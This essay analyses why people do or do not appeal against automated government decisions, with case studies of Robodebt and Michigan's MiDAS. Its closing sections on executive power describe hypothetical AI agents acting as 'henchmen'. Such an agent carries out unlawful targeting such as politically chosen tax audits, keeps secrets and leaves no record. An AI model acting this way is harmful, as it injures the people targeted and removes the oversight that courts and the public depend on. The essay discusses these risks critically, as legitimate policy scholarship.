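An appeal is then worth £100 to either of them but costs £150, so nobody appeals and all 100 mistakes stand. On these figures, people would appeal only if more than two in eleven demands were wrong.

Real recipients don't know the error rate, so they have to guess it from the system's reputation. A good reputation would make them less hopeful of winning. The victims of an opaque system that is right 99% of the time might therefore be the least likely to appeal, although there would also be fewer of them.

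People may also not know that they can appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that American states using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions, explain them properly or say how to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal against a platform's decision. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply. In the inequality, not knowing how to appeal raises *c*, and not expecting a reply lowers *p*.

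Automation can also make it easier to see who was wronged. A rule-based system can print every figure and condition it used, which is more detail than many officials give. The woman might then put her chance of winning an appeal at 90%, and the man his at 1%.

A learned system can't always give reasons in this form, so developers sometimes provide a counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have produced a different result. A refused applicant for the heating grant might learn that she would have got it with savings of £10,000 or less. If she has only £9,000, she can see that the agency has the wrong figure. If she has £11,000 and Parliament has raised the limit to £12,000, the explanation still gives the old limit and may convince her that the refusal was right. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes, the information a person needs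 to contest a decision can be simple or highly complex, depending on what went wrong.

### When an appeal costs almost nothing

Language models reduce the other side of the inequality, the cost of appealing. Suppose a chatbot can write the appeal against the £1,000 demand, and the cost falls from £150 to £20. The table shows who appeals in each situation.

| The decision | Wronged person's expected gain | Other person's expected gain | Cost | Who appeals |
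|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | £600 | £50 | £150 | Only the wronged |
| Opaque | £100 | £100 | £150 | Nobody |
| Explained | £600 | £50 | £20 | Everybody |
| Opaque | £100 | £100 | £20 | Everybody |
| Fully explained | £900 | £10 | £20 | Only the wronged |

If everybody appeals and the chances of 60% and 5% are accurate, the tribunal hears 1,100 cases. It corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but also wrongly cancels 50 of the 1,000 correct debts. That may still be better than leaving all the mistakes in place, particularly if a wrong debt does far more harm than a wrong cancellation. But the agency would pay for eleven times as many hearings to correct the same number of mistakes as when only people with incorrect debts appealed.

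*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses much the same inequality to model a person with a legal problem, who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up. Cheaper drafting leads some people who would have given up, and some who would have hired a lawyer, to represent themselves, so the number of self-represented cases can rise by more than the total number of cases. In American federal courts, the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. The three researchers work for an AI company, but the court figures don't depend on its products.

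*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for signs of AI in the text of complaints written by people without lawyers, mostly in first lawsuits rather than appeals. It did not observe whether these people used AI. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. This would be expected if easier drafting brings in weaker cases, although the AI may also have written worse complaints.

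By contrast, the share of plaintiffs who represented themselves fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and by 3.7 points in immigration cases. These categories are the most relevant to appeals because they largely involve people challenging a government decision. American lawyers often take disability benefit cases in return for part of the back payment, so the cost of drafting may never have been the main obstacle to bringing one.

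Claims to British employment tribunals rose by 39% in a year, and judges have warned that AI is adding to the volume and complexity of submissions (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*). In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) point out that tribunals hearing appeals against public bodies have record backlogs, and ask whether AI is part of the explanation. Backlogs have many causes, including a shortage of judges. But if easier drafting adds to them, wronged people will have to wait longer, and appealing will become more burdensome again.

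Courts can respond by refusing to hear appeals. In October 2026 Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's appeal court, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Courts could also charge a fee, which at £100 would raise the cost of appealing in the example to £120 and restore the sorting, but only if the agency explained its decisions. Without explanations, both people would still expect to gain £100, so the fee would deter both. A fee would also exclude wronged people who don't have £100.

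Shavell suggested in 2010 that appellants should be able to ask for a cheap preliminary review before a full appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs everyone involved a combined $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. A case with a 25% chance of success is not worth a full appeal, since the expected benefit is only $62,500. If the review could show whether the chance is really 10% or 90%, about 19% of such cases would turn out to be strong, and a full appeal in each of those would be worth $125,000 more than it cost. That averages about $23,400 per case reviewed, slightly more than the $20,000 cost of the review. AI could make the review far cheaper, but a machine might then decide which appeals a person hears.

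### One mistake with ten thousand victims

When the same software error affects thousands of people, one successful appeal could lead the agency to correct it for all of them, but the person who appeals receives only her own share of the benefit. Suppose a program underpays 10,000 people by £60 each. Together they have lost £600,000, which would justify paying a lawyer £20,000 to challenge the program. But no victim would spend even £150 to recover £60, however sure she was of winning. Shavell makes the same point about rulings that set precedents, which may be worth a great deal to society but nothing extra to the appellant. Each victim may also wait for someone else to pay, or never find out that there are others.

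One determined person is enough to break the deadlock, and a charity or trade union can act for many people at once. Cheap drafting also helps, since a £60 claim that costs £20 to pursue is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above one in three. But the agency could still pay £60 to each person who complains and leave the program as it is. The next section describes how the victims of Australia's Robodebt, which was also a shared error, responded.

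### Why an agency may accept defeat

A person with one debt cares about that debt, but an agency that has issued thousands also cares about the legal rule a case could set for the others. In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter called such parties repeat players and argued that they can choose which cases to fight based on the rule each might set.

Suppose an agency's software has issued 10,000 demands for £1,000 each, based on a doubtful reading of the law. A hundred people appeal to a first-level tribunal and win. In many legal systems, including the British one, these rulings set no binding precedent, so the agency can cancel those 100 debts, lose £100,000 and go on collecting the other £9.9 million. If it appeals to a higher court and loses, the precedent will cost it the whole £10 million.

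Leaving aside legal fees, and writing *q* for the agency's chance of winning in the higher court, it saves money by appealing only if

*(1 − q) × £10,000,000 < £100,000*

so it would need to be more than 99% sure of winning. The people who won at the tribunal can't take the question higher either, because they already have what they asked for. The higher court may therefore never hear about the doubtful rule, although the tribunal has rejected it a hundred times.

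Cheap AI-written appeals could force an agency to settle a question that it would rather leave open. If all 10,000 people appealed and won, the agency would lose £10 million anyway, so it would have a strong reason to ask the higher court for a ruling.

The calculation assumes that the agency cares only about money. Officials have a duty to apply the law correctly, and some would want a clear ruling even if it went against them. A private company that uses similar software has no such duty, and it can also settle with the few customers who complain if they agree to keep the terms secret.

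### How the threat of appeal shapes decisions

The possibility of an appeal can improve decisions even if nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell 2006) models an official who has his own idea of the right result and knows that an appeal court would replace his decision with the correct one. Suppose the correct award is £1,000 and an appeal costs each side £150. The official can award anything from £850 to £1,150 without making an appeal worthwhile, so he stays within that range. If the cost of appealing falls to £20, the range shrinks to £980–£1,020.

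This discipline is weaker if only one side can appeal. In Shavell's example, a person claiming benefits will challenge an award that is too low but not one that is too high. The discipline also depends on losers recognising a bad decision. If they all think their chances are poor, the official, or the agency that runs the software, has much more room for error.

The threat of appeal can make decisions worse. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, models a judge who has no preference between the parties but dislikes being reversed. The loser decides how much effort to put into an appeal, and more effort makes him more likely to find a mistake. This effort is easier for the stronger party. If the judge cares more about avoiding reversal than about getting the case right, she will favour the stronger party in close cases, because the weaker one is less likely to expose a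 mistake. In one of Hübert's numerical examples, she rules for the weaker party only if she is at least about 56% sure that he is right.

A judge who cares little about reversal does the opposite in this model. She rules against the stronger party in close cases and relies on his appeal to reveal any mistake. She also puts less work into the case than she would if there were no appeals. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, likewise conclude that a right to appeal in criminal cases has an ambiguous effect on accuracy, partly because it changes how hard trial courts try. An agency could do the same with software, testing it less and expecting the public to report the faults, which would be a mistake if the public couldn't see them.

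### Mistakes that nobody can challenge

Morse (2020), in *When Robots Make Legal Mistakes*, applies this reasoning to automated systems. She uses "robot" to mean any system that makes legal decisions on its own, including tax software such as TurboTax. A robot can be too lax or too strict, and either the government or private customers can use it, so there are four kinds of mistake. Her table uses pollution limits, but her examples of taxes and benefits fit it too.

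| Mistake | Private system, such as tax software | Government system, such as benefits software |
|---|---|---|
| Too lax | Claims a deduction the law doesn't allow. The tax authority can challenge it. | Pays someone without all the required information. Usually nobody can challenge it in court. |
| Too strict | Leaves out a deduction the law allows. The tax authority won't object, though the customer can change software. | Refuses someone who qualifies. The applicant can appeal. |

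Morse argues that, other things being equal, automated systems will favour the mistakes that are less open to challenge. This tendency is stronger if a system can't produce reasons for its decisions, because they are then harder to defend in court. Private systems would therefore tend to become too strict with their users, and government systems too generous. This reverses the usual expectation that companies do less than the law requires and officials demand more.

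Her example of how this might happen comes from Houston, where the school district used a secret algorithm to evaluate teachers, partly from their students' test scores. Nobody could check a teacher's score by recalculating it, because a change to one teacher's data affected everyone else's score. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' union to pursue its claim that this was unfair. The district could respond by revealing how the algorithm worked. It could also stop ranking teachers against one another, which would make its decisions easier to defend and might make teachers' jobs more secure.

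Morse presents the wish to avoid challenges as only one of several incentives. A tax software company also wants customers, and some of them prefer large refunds to safe ones. A benefits agency may be under pressure to save money.

The example of the £1,000 demand suggests a more serious problem with her prediction for governments. She assumes that people will challenge a wrongful refusal if the harm is large or noticeable enough. But opacity makes it harder for people to notice that a refusal is wrong, as well as harder for the agency to defend it. If applicants can't tell that they were wronged, the agency can save money by being too strict, with little risk of a challenge. Her prediction seems more likely to hold where applicants have lawyers and a lot at stake, as companies seeking pollution permits do. With benefit claimants, the mistakes least likely to be challenged may be small refusals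 that look correct.

A dispute over American patents shows how hard such predictions are to test, even with human officials. The patent office faces appeals only when it refuses a patent. According to a 2011 essay by Ouellette, the legal scholar Jonathan Masur concluded that the office approves doubtful patents to avoid appeals, gradually expanding what people can patent. Ouellette considers his model too simple, partly because it underestimates the Supreme Court's role in redrawing the limits. In *Inflation Indicators*, Masur accepted that his model would be wrong if the office kept challenging the appeal court's law and tolerated many reversals for a long time. But he expected the expansion to be slow and irregular, so a few years of contrary evidence wouldn't refute his model.

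### Who would have the incentive?

The people who choose, adjust and sell software for deciding benefits claims may care a great deal about losing appeals, even though the software has no stake in them. A manager whose department has a target for fewer reversals can lower the threshold for approving claims from people who are likely to appeal. A supplier can advertise that few people have successfully challenged its system. An agency may prefer to withhold an explanation that would reveal its mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that institutions have a reason to hide their errors, because they can lose trust or face legal liability if people detect them.

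A learned system can acquire the same tendency without anyone intending it, if its developers count only reversed decisions as mistakes. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people in each of two towns, and 100 refusals in each town are wrong. In the first town, which has a free advice centre, half of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 60% of those win. In the second town, nobody appeals. The developers therefore count 30 mistakes in the first town and none in the second. If they retrain the system on these records, they will teach it to be more careful in the first town.

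The same thing can happen when an agency compares two versions of a program and keeps the one with fewer successful appeals. That version may be more accurate, or its letters may be harder to understand. The agency can't tell which from appeal figures alone, so it would have to check a random sample of decisions, including some that nobody challenged. Shavell's 2006 article compares appeals with random checks and finds appeals cheaper, because litigants already know a good deal about the decisions in their own cases. Litigants lose that knowledge when the system is opaque, so appeals lose much of their cost advantage.

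## Who has in fact appealed against automated decisions?

In an American survey, most people who thought an algorithm had unfairly refused someone unemployment benefits said they would appeal if it happened to them. In two real welfare schemes, in Australia and Michigan, software wrongly accused huge numbers of people, and few of them appealed.

### What people say they would do

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research organisation RAND, gave 5,000 Americans two short stories. In the first, a well-qualified person applied for a job, completed a video interview and did not get an offer. In the second, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's application for unemployment benefits as possible fraud and refused it. The researchers randomly varied whether an algorithm or human staff made each decision.

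People judged the algorithm much more harshly. About 65% of those who read that an algorithm had rejected the job applicant thought the process unfair, compared with 23% of those who read about human recruiters. In the benefits story, the shares were 70% and 42%.

The researchers then asked people what they would do if the same thing happened to them. The table shows how many of those who thought the decision unfair were likely to take each step. A class action is a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint.

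| Likely response | Job, algorithm | Job, human | Benefits, algorithm | Benefits, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| Join a class action | 48.0% | 41.7% | 61.1% | 55.8% |
| Sue | 24.6% | 27.5% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Do nothing | 56.5% | 56.7% | 23.8% | 32.6% |

In the job story, the only statistically significant difference between the algorithm and the human was in willingness to join a class action. In the benefits story, every difference was significant except the one in willingness to sue. People rated each step separately, and some said both that they would probably do nothing and that they would probably appeal, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what they would do.

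Treyger and colleagues conclude that people are slightly more willing to take legal action against an algorithm's decision than against a human one. But the table leaves out a larger effect: far more people thought the algorithm's decision unfair in the first place. Of everyone who read that an algorithm had refused the benefits, about 61% both thought this unfair and were likely to appeal, compared with about 33% of those who read that a human official had refused them. In the job story, the figures were 32% and 11%. If people behaved as they said they would, automating these decisions could produce many more appeals, mainly because more people would feel wronged.

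In the previous section's inequality, a person appeals if her chance of winning (*p*) times the value of winning (*V*) is greater than the burden of appealing (*c*). When people thought a decision unfair but would probably do nothing about it, the survey asked them why. In the job story, the most common reason was a low *V*. More than 80% said the harm was not serious enough, whether a human or an algorithm had decided. In the benefits story, only about 10% said so, and more people mentioned the effort, the expense or the poor odds.

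The survey provides no evidence for some legal scholars' worry that people won't challenge algorithms because they can't tell who is responsible. In the benefits story, 15% of those who would do nothing about the algorithm's decision said it was hard to know whom to blame, compared with 27% for the human decision. In the job story, people were also less likely to think their odds were poor against an algorithm (44%) than against human recruiters (61%). Only the difference in perceived odds was statistically significant, and the researchers put all these answers in an appendix because so few people gave them.

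The survey made the choice to appeal easier than it usually is. In the benefits story, participants knew the decision was wrong. A real claimant may not know this, and has to find the letter, understand it and collect evidence before a deadline.

### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It began as a pilot in 2015, moved online in September 2016 and ended in June 2020. The Department of Human Services ran it with the Department of Social Services. The judge Emilios Kyrou describes how it worked in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024).

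People on benefits who also had part-time or casual work reported their earnings every fortnight, because their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed the total an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

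Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her employer reported A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. While on benefits she truthfully reported earning nothing, but the average makes it look as if she had hidden A$500 every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software would calculate an overpayment of

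*13 × 0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$2,275*

The department also charged a 10% "recovery fee" because it assumed the overpayment was the recipient's fault. The student would therefore owe about A$2,500, although she had reported everything correctly.

Before Robodebt, the department also compared its records with the tax office's, but an official then investigated the most suspicious cases and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of the discrepancies used to end in a debt. Under the new scheme, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed they owed the money. It then took instalments from their benefits, seized tax refunds or sent debt collectors.

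Terry Carney, a law professor who had heard Robodebt appeals as a tribunal member, compared the scheme's income averaging to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26. The law required the department to prove each debt from what the person actually earned in each fortnight. The department's lawyers had warned in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law.

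### Why so few people challenged their debts

The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people, according to the University of Sydney, where Carney taught. He calculates that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of these debts. This figure understates how many people objected, because they had to ask the department for an internal review before going to the tribunal, and some presumably got their debts cancelled or reduced at that stage.

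From July 2016 to March 2018, 450 people appealed to the tribunal, according to figures given to an Australian Senate committee and reported by the website YourLifeChoices. The tribunal had decided 416 of their cases. It set aside 141 debts (34%), changed 10 and left 265 as they were.

A success rate of one in three doesn't necessarily mean that most of the debts were sound. A later public inquiry, the Robodebt Royal Commission, found only around 114 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that accepted averaging, so most of the 265 unsuccessful appeals probably failed for other reasons. For example, some people may have owed money according to their pay slips.

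Even with a one-in-three chance of success, an appeal against a debt of A$2,500 would have been worth more than A$800 on average. That would justify several days' work for someone living on benefits, so low stakes did not hold most people back. Carney's explanation involves both *p* and *c*. Many recipients feared they had done something wrong, even if they hadn't, and assumed the agency must know what it was doing, so they tried to pay as quickly as possible. Their estimate of *p* was therefore far too low, and nothing in the letter would have corrected it.

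Appealing also took a lot of effort. The department made recipients disprove the debt, which shifted much of the work of investigating it to them. Some debts went back to 2010, and people had to find old pay slips or ask for copies from employers who had since closed or refused to help. They then had to go through up to two internal reviews before reaching the tribunal.

The student in the example knew what she had earned, so in principle she could tell that the debt was wrong. But she could use that knowledge only if she understood that the agency had averaged her income and that it wasn't allowed to.

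### The rulings that stayed secret

Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions, according to Kyrou. Carney counts only 220 rulings that invalidated Robodebt debts, perhaps because he uses a narrower definition. The government did not appeal against any of them.

The tribunal had two tiers. The first held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions in these cases. Either side could then ask the second tier to review the case, and the second tier usually did publish. A person who won at the first tier had no reason to go further, so only an appeal by the government could have made the question public. The government never appealed, so other recipients could not learn that people with the same kind of debt had won.

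Carney's first ruling on the scheme, in March 2017, shows how this worked. He ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department sent nobody, only written arguments that skipped two of his questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. He ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it did not cancel anyone else's debt because of it or mention it to the tribunal in later cases.

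Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year. In September, after almost 40 years of tribunal work, he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that the government had removed critics to prevent scrutiny. Carney said he was pleased in the end, because leaving let him criticise the scheme publicly sooner.

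The department's behaviour fits the earlier calculation about repeat players, in which an agency accepts a hundred small defeats to avoid one ruling that would apply to everybody. Direct evidence of this motive comes from an internal recommendation in May 2018 not to challenge one decision, on the grounds that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

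More often, the reason the department's lawyers gave was that the tribunal had made no legal error. If they believed this, the department should have stopped averaging. Instead, it continued on the grounds that some tribunal members still accepted the method. The Royal Commission found that the decisions accepting it, unlike Carney's, had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

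Two people eventually took the question to the Federal Court. The first filed her case in February 2019, and in May, as the hearing approached, the government wiped her debt. With no debt left to dispute, the case could not settle the question. In terms of the inequality, this reduced the value of winning almost to nothing. The government wiped the second person's debt too, but refused to pay interest on the money it had already taken. The court therefore still had a dispute to decide, and in November 2019 it ruled against the scheme.

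The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment, which found that the government could have avoided the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing if it disagreed with them. An appeal by the government, even one it expected to lose, would have helped recipients more than their own appeals did, because the result would have been public.

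### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find and punish fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. It was a rule-based system, and "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The judge described the steps as follows:

1. The software compared a claimant's file with her employer's wage reports. If it detected a discrepancy, it sent her a questionnaire.
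2. She had 10 days to answer if she received her letters online, or 14 days if she received them by post.
3. If she didn't answer in time, the agency's rules treated her as having lied on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if she also said that she had not meant to give false information.
4. The software issued notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.
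5. She had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes with government agencies.
6. If she did not appeal, the software demanded payment, then intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could finally take part of her wages.

Staff could carry out most of these steps, but they followed the same rules. The software could not determine whether someone had intended to mislead the agency, although intent separates fraud from a mistake.

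People could get into trouble by assuming they could ignore the questionnaire. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to make clear that the form was about fraud and that answering was mandatory, but the agency's new form made neither point clear. CSG had also wanted an examiner to review the software's recommendations. But it urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud, and to spread earnings evenly over a period if neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. Spreading earnings this way resembles the averaging in Robodebt.

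Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The agency often posted its notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer received benefits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling in the same litigation, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described most claimants as unaware until it was too late, though the case was at an early stage and the court had not yet tested the evidence. The agency could accept a late appeal if there was a good reason for the delay, but its notices did not mention this.

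One of these claimants was Teddy Broe, whose case appears in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In July 2014 the agency decided that he had been ineligible for benefits he received the year before, and he soon owed more than $8,000, including penalties and interest. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain that he had not seen its messages because he no longer used the account they were sent to. The agency rejected his appeal as late and seized his tax refunds. In November it reconsidered, decided in his favour and returned the money.

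The agency sometimes collected money even from people who appealed on time. Grant Bauserman protested promptly when the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. The agency did not accept until September that he had been entitled to his benefits. Bauserman therefore could not keep the money during his appeal, as debtors usually can.

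Some claimants were partly responsible for missing their notices. Patti Jo Cahoo had chosen email alerts, and she admitted deleting some and leaving letters in her online account unread. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved without updating her address. But the agency could have predicted that people who had found work would stop checking an unemployment account, and it treated a failure to respond as a confession.

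### Forty-four thousand false findings

In late 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud findings that the computer had made on its own. They found no fraud in 20,965 of those they reviewed, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The full review found a slightly lower error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), released in August, gives the results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. An investigator had also been involved in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, about 44,000 false findings of fraud had gone unchallenged.

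In most of the reversed cases, the agency still thought it had overpaid the claimant, but accepted that the claimant had not meant to deceive it. The main benefit of winning an appeal was therefore escaping the penalty, which could be far larger than the original debt. The agency had demanded that Cahoo repay $7,095 in benefits and pay another $28,380 as a penalty.

Claimants resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period through appeals, or about 7% of the total. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. At that rate, an appeal against Cahoo's penalty would have been worth about $26,000 on average, enough to justify any plausible amount of paperwork for someone who knew about it.

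The inequality describes a person weighing up whether to appeal, but many people in Michigan never had the chance to weigh it up. Someone who doesn't know about a decision can't estimate *p* or *V*. Once the deadline has passed, *c* includes persuading the agency to accept a late appeal, which the person may not know is possible. The large penalties should have led to more appeals than usual, but they could only influence people who had read the notices.

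Whether people appealed was also a poor guide to whether they had been wronged. Under the theory in the previous section, those who appeal should mostly be innocent and those who don't should mostly be guilty. In Michigan, about 92% of the fraud findings that people appealed were overturned, but about 70% of the findings that nobody appealed were also wrong.

People who did appeal could wait a long time. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Most of these probably didn't concern fraud, since so few people appealed against fraud findings. An attorney told the station that claimants took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to learn on arrival that the case was over and they had won.

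These figures don't show how much of the problem was due to automation. People also accept wrong decisions by human officials, and neither Australia nor Michigan randomly assigned claimants to a machine or a person. Michigan came closer to a comparison, because investigators had handled only some of the cases. But when the agency announced its results, it did not split the 4,955 appeals by whether an investigator had handled the case, so we can't tell which group was more likely to appeal.

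### Would a chatbot have helped?

Robodebt and MiDAS ended before ChatGPT appeared. A recipient today could ask a language model to explain the debt letter and write the appeal, and the recent rise in cases brought by people without lawyers suggests that many are doing something similar. But the rise comes mostly from people who already know they have a dispute and want help with the writing. Writing the appeal was only one of the obstacles in Australia and a minor one in Michigan.

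In Australia, a chatbot could have asked the student whether she had worked all year, spotted the averaging and told her that the department had to prove the debt. That would have raised her estimate of *p*, which probably mattered more than saving her an evening of writing. It could also have pointed her to Carney's 2018 article. But it could not have told her about the hundreds of rulings in favour of people like her, because the tribunal had not published them. It also could not have retrieved pay slips from an employer that no longer existed.

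In Michigan, a claimant would have benefited most from an assistant that watched her email and online account and warned her that she had ten days to answer. An AI agent could do this now, if she had set one up and given it access to an account she no longer thought about. Extending the deadline, or sending a letter and then phoning people who didn't reply, would have been simpler and would also have protected people without an assistant.

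Easier drafting is likely to matter more for camera fines. The driver usually gets the letter, can look at the photograph and remembers whether she was there, so she can often estimate her chance of winning (*p*) quite well. But the amount at stake (*V*) is small, and a discount for paying early makes an appeal even less attractive. Her decision therefore depends heavily on *c*, the term a chatbot can reduce most.

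### Lawsuits on behalf of everyone

Most victims of both schemes got relief through lawsuits other people had brought. In Australia, hundreds of tribunal rulings had failed to stop the scheme, but a Federal Court case in 2019 succeeded because the judgment was public and the government could not treat it as applying to only one person. In Michigan, a federal lawsuit against agency officials led to a settlement under which the state suspended collection and reviewed its automated findings. Claimants who had missed the appeal deadline, or had never heard of the accusation, could then have their cases corrected without appealing. When the agency finished its review in August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

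Joining a class action was also the only step in the RAND survey that people were significantly more willing to take against the algorithm than against a human in both stories, perhaps because they assumed that the algorithm had made the same mistake with many others. A class action also lowers *c* for each person, since one set of lawyers can prove the fault for the whole group.

However, somebody has to sue, and by then the harm may be old. The Australian court ruled more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision. Bauserman sued the Michigan agency in September 2015 on behalf of everyone in his position. The agency argued that the claims were late and that the state's constitution gave the claimants no right to damages. In July 2022, almost seven years after he sued, the Michigan Supreme Court decided that the claimants could seek damages and sent the case back to the lower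 court.

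## Who gains power when enforcement and judging need fewer people?

Collecting taxes, fining drivers and deciding cases used to take many people, so governments depended on their cooperation. Critics of automation fear that without these people, rulers will meet less resistance, courts will lose their defenders, power will pass to software companies, and the public will argue less about the law. These effects would come about in different ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

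### Officials who can refuse

In 1972 an aide to President Richard Nixon gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a list of the president's political enemies. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts that the leaders of the IRS and the Treasury declined to base audits on it. Nixon could have fired them, but they thought they had an independent duty to carry out the law faithfully.

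Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the real limit on American presidents has always been practical, not constitutional. Nearly three million people work in the federal bureaucracy, and they may delay an order, misread it or never hear about it. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

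Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks AI could remove this friction. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo in the government against his likely wishes, even on questions he had never considered. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate. Rozenshtein added in an interview with Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that officials might need approval from this "oracle" before they could act. He also guessed that decisions in individual cases, on matters such as benefits, immigration and tax, make up about 99% of the executive branch's work by volume. If software made those decisions, the White House could change all of them by changing the software.

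He also worries that a president could order a single system to find everyone who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against them all. A president with enough machines could argue that his constitutional duty to execute the laws allows or even requires him to enforce them fully.

Selective enforcement may be the greater danger. If a system can detect every breach of the law, it will find something against almost everyone, and whoever controls it can choose whom to pursue. Nixon needed tax officials to cooperate to have his opponents audited, but a later president might need only a small change to the program that selects tax returns for audit.

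Officials can also expose what they have seen. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because individuals spoke up, as O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026). They expect government AI systems to keep secrets by default, which would give officials a reason to use the systems for their most controversial work.

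The number of people involved matters even if nearly all of them stay silent. Suppose each person who knows about an abuse has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 2,000 people know, somebody will almost certainly talk. If only 20 know, the chance that anybody will is

*1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10%*

Rozenshtein says that in Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analysing video, 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000. The number of people involved matters less for refusal, because a ruler can replace one official who refuses. Refusal stops an order only if many people refuse or if those who do are hard to replace.

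Human officials are an unreliable check. At My Lai in 1968, some American soldiers refused to take part, but their unit still killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and the public did not find out until late 1969. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt despite its own lawyers' warning. In Michigan, however, consultants complained that staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud, which suggests that the staff were holding the agency back. The state later reversed fraud findings made by the computer alone at nearly twice the rate of those involving an investigator. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but this is some of the best evidence that having people involved protects the public.

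There is little evidence so far that AI has increased presidential control. Rozenshtein's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which in 2025 used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to emails about their jobs. He told Goldsmith that he didn't know how far the project had gone. Goldsmith doubted that a model could reliably predict a president's wishes, especially if those wishes kept changing. Rozenshtein then made a more modest claim, that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch.

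### Building machines that refuse

If machines replace officials who could refuse unlawful orders, perhaps the machines should refuse such orders too. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this for AI agents that carry out government surveillance, investigations, prosecutions and imprisonment. Developers would train the agents to obey a core set of laws, including the constitution and criminal law, even when an official told them to break it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman", because it would be loyal to its boss and the threat of prison would not deter it. At the tax service, it could pick the president's opponents for audit and leave no record of a deliberate decision for those opponents to challenge in court.

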